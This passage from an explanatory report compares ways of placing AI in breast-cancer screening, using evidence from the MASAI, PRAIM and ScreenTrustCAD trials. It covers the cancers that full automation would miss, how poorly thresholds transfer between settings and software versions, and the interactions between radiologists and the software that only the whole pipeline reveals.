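| Placement | Who reads the mammograms | Who can still catch a cancer that the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, as in MASAI | One radiologist for most, two for the riskiest | One radiologist, who has seen the low score |
| Replacing the second reader | One radiologist for all | One radiologist, who need not see the score |
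| Deciding confident cases for both readers | Radiologists for referred cases only | Nobody, until symptoms or the next screening |
| Alert after a normal reading | Two radiologists for all | Both radiologists |

MASAI removed the second reader from about 92% of mammograms and kept one for those most likely to show cancer. PRAIM kept both readers but changed how they divided their time. They spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others.

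Radiologists who spend less time on a mammogram may also read it less carefully. Among mammograms that the AI rated normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000), compared with 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) in the comparison group. The AI's "normal" tag may have led radiologists to overlook some cancers, but the numbers are small and the radiologists chose which cases to read with AI.

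This affects the case for full automation. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than standard double reading. It would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, or about 36 if the comparison group's rate better reflects what careful readers would find.

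Automation would miss 20 to 36 cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts. This makes it look attractive on average, but the missed cancers and the alerts affect different women. A programme could keep the alerts without automating anything, so it should weigh the 20 to 36 missed cancers against the reading time saved.

Removing the last human check also makes a software fault more dangerous. If an update made the AI rate one type of cancer too low, two radiologists would still see those mammograms under the alert design, but nobody would under automation. The first sign of the fault might then be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) observe in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* that AI compares well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader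 systems used in Australia, Sweden and the UK.

### Whether results transfer

MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM all found at least as many cancers with AI as without it, with no clear increase in recalls. They used different software and covered two countries, so the general finding is fairly robust, but the size of the benefit is not. Detection rose by 29% in MASAI and 4% in ScreenTrustCAD, although both took place in Sweden. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software or the way it fitted into the readers' work could explain the difference, but the trials cannot show which.

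Thresholds transfer poorly to new data. After the British simulation, the researchers ran Google's AI on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and they had to recalibrate the threshold because the data had shifted. In MASAI, Transpara's settings should have put about 10% of mammograms in the highest-risk group, but only 7.2% landed there, so about 1,500 fewer women than expected had two readers. Leibig and colleagues set their standalone AI to match radiologists' sensitivity on one set of mammograms, but it fell 2.6 percentage points short at the two new sites. Decision referral kept its advantage there, perhaps because radiologists still handled the uncertain cases.

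Although the software connection is modular, changing the product can also remove the benefit. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC to five commercial products that detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false positives by 5–15% with three products. With the other two, no rule based on their confidence scores could have significantly improved results. Even where CoDoC works, it needs past cases with known outcomes from each new setting. For British mammograms, its training data comprised 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers.

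Countries differ in the human stages too. In Germany, two radiologists read independently, and a suspicion from either one leads to a consensus conference. In the UK, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, so replacing the second reader with AI removes a partly dependent judgement there, rather than an independent one as in Germany. Recall rates under standard double reading also differed, at 1.9% of women in MASAI and about 3.8% in PRAIM, so Swedish readers had fewer false alarms to eliminate. MASAI included women from age 40, while PRAIM began at 50.

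Even the same measure can mean different things in different studies. A single radiologist's sensitivity was 87% in the German simulation and 44% in the British one. The German figure is based only on cancers that double reading found, while the British figure also includes cancers found during 39 months of follow-up. Using either figure in another programme's contract would be misleading.

Another obstacle is that the best evidence will usually be about software that the maker has since replaced, because interval cancers take at least two years to count. MASAI recruited women in 2021 and 2022, and its results on interval cancers, which apply to version 1.7.0 of Transpara, appeared in January 2026. PRAIM measured a series of versions, because Vara updated its AI models three times during the study's 20 months.

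A screening programme should therefore treat the AI product, its thresholds and its placement as one module. If any of them changes, the programme can run the new arrangement silently on local mammograms and reset the thresholds before relying on it. This is far cheaper than another trial of 100,000 women, but it can't show how radiologists will respond. A new randomised trial is much easier to justify when the change removes a human reader than when it only adds an alert.

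### What only the whole pipeline could show

An interval cancer has passed through every stage, and it is often unclear whether any stage failed. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), they could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. A programme can compare interval cancer rates between two whole pipelines, as MASAI did, but it can't assume that each interval cancer was a reader's mistake.

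MASAI also changed several things at once. It removed second readings, showed readers a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Its results apply to these changes together, so a programme that adopted the sorting but hid the scores would be using an untested design. A trial with separate groups for each feature could measure their individual effects, though it would need many more women.

The readers may also have changed during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported screening found about 20% more cancers than standard reading. The increase over the whole trial was 29%, which implies roughly 60% among the last 26,000 women. Some of that jump is probably chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps trusting it more. If so, the human stage improved without a change in the AI version.

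PRAIM revealed a problem that testing the AI and the radiologists separately would not have found. Vara's viewer and the radiologists' usual one did not display each other's annotations properly, which was inconvenient in consensus conferences. Vara's viewer also could not enlarge all four images together until an update during the study. Some radiologists therefore read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, where the safety net could not alert them. In effect, these radiologists were routing the most suspicious cases away from the AI, which nobody had designed the pipeline to do.
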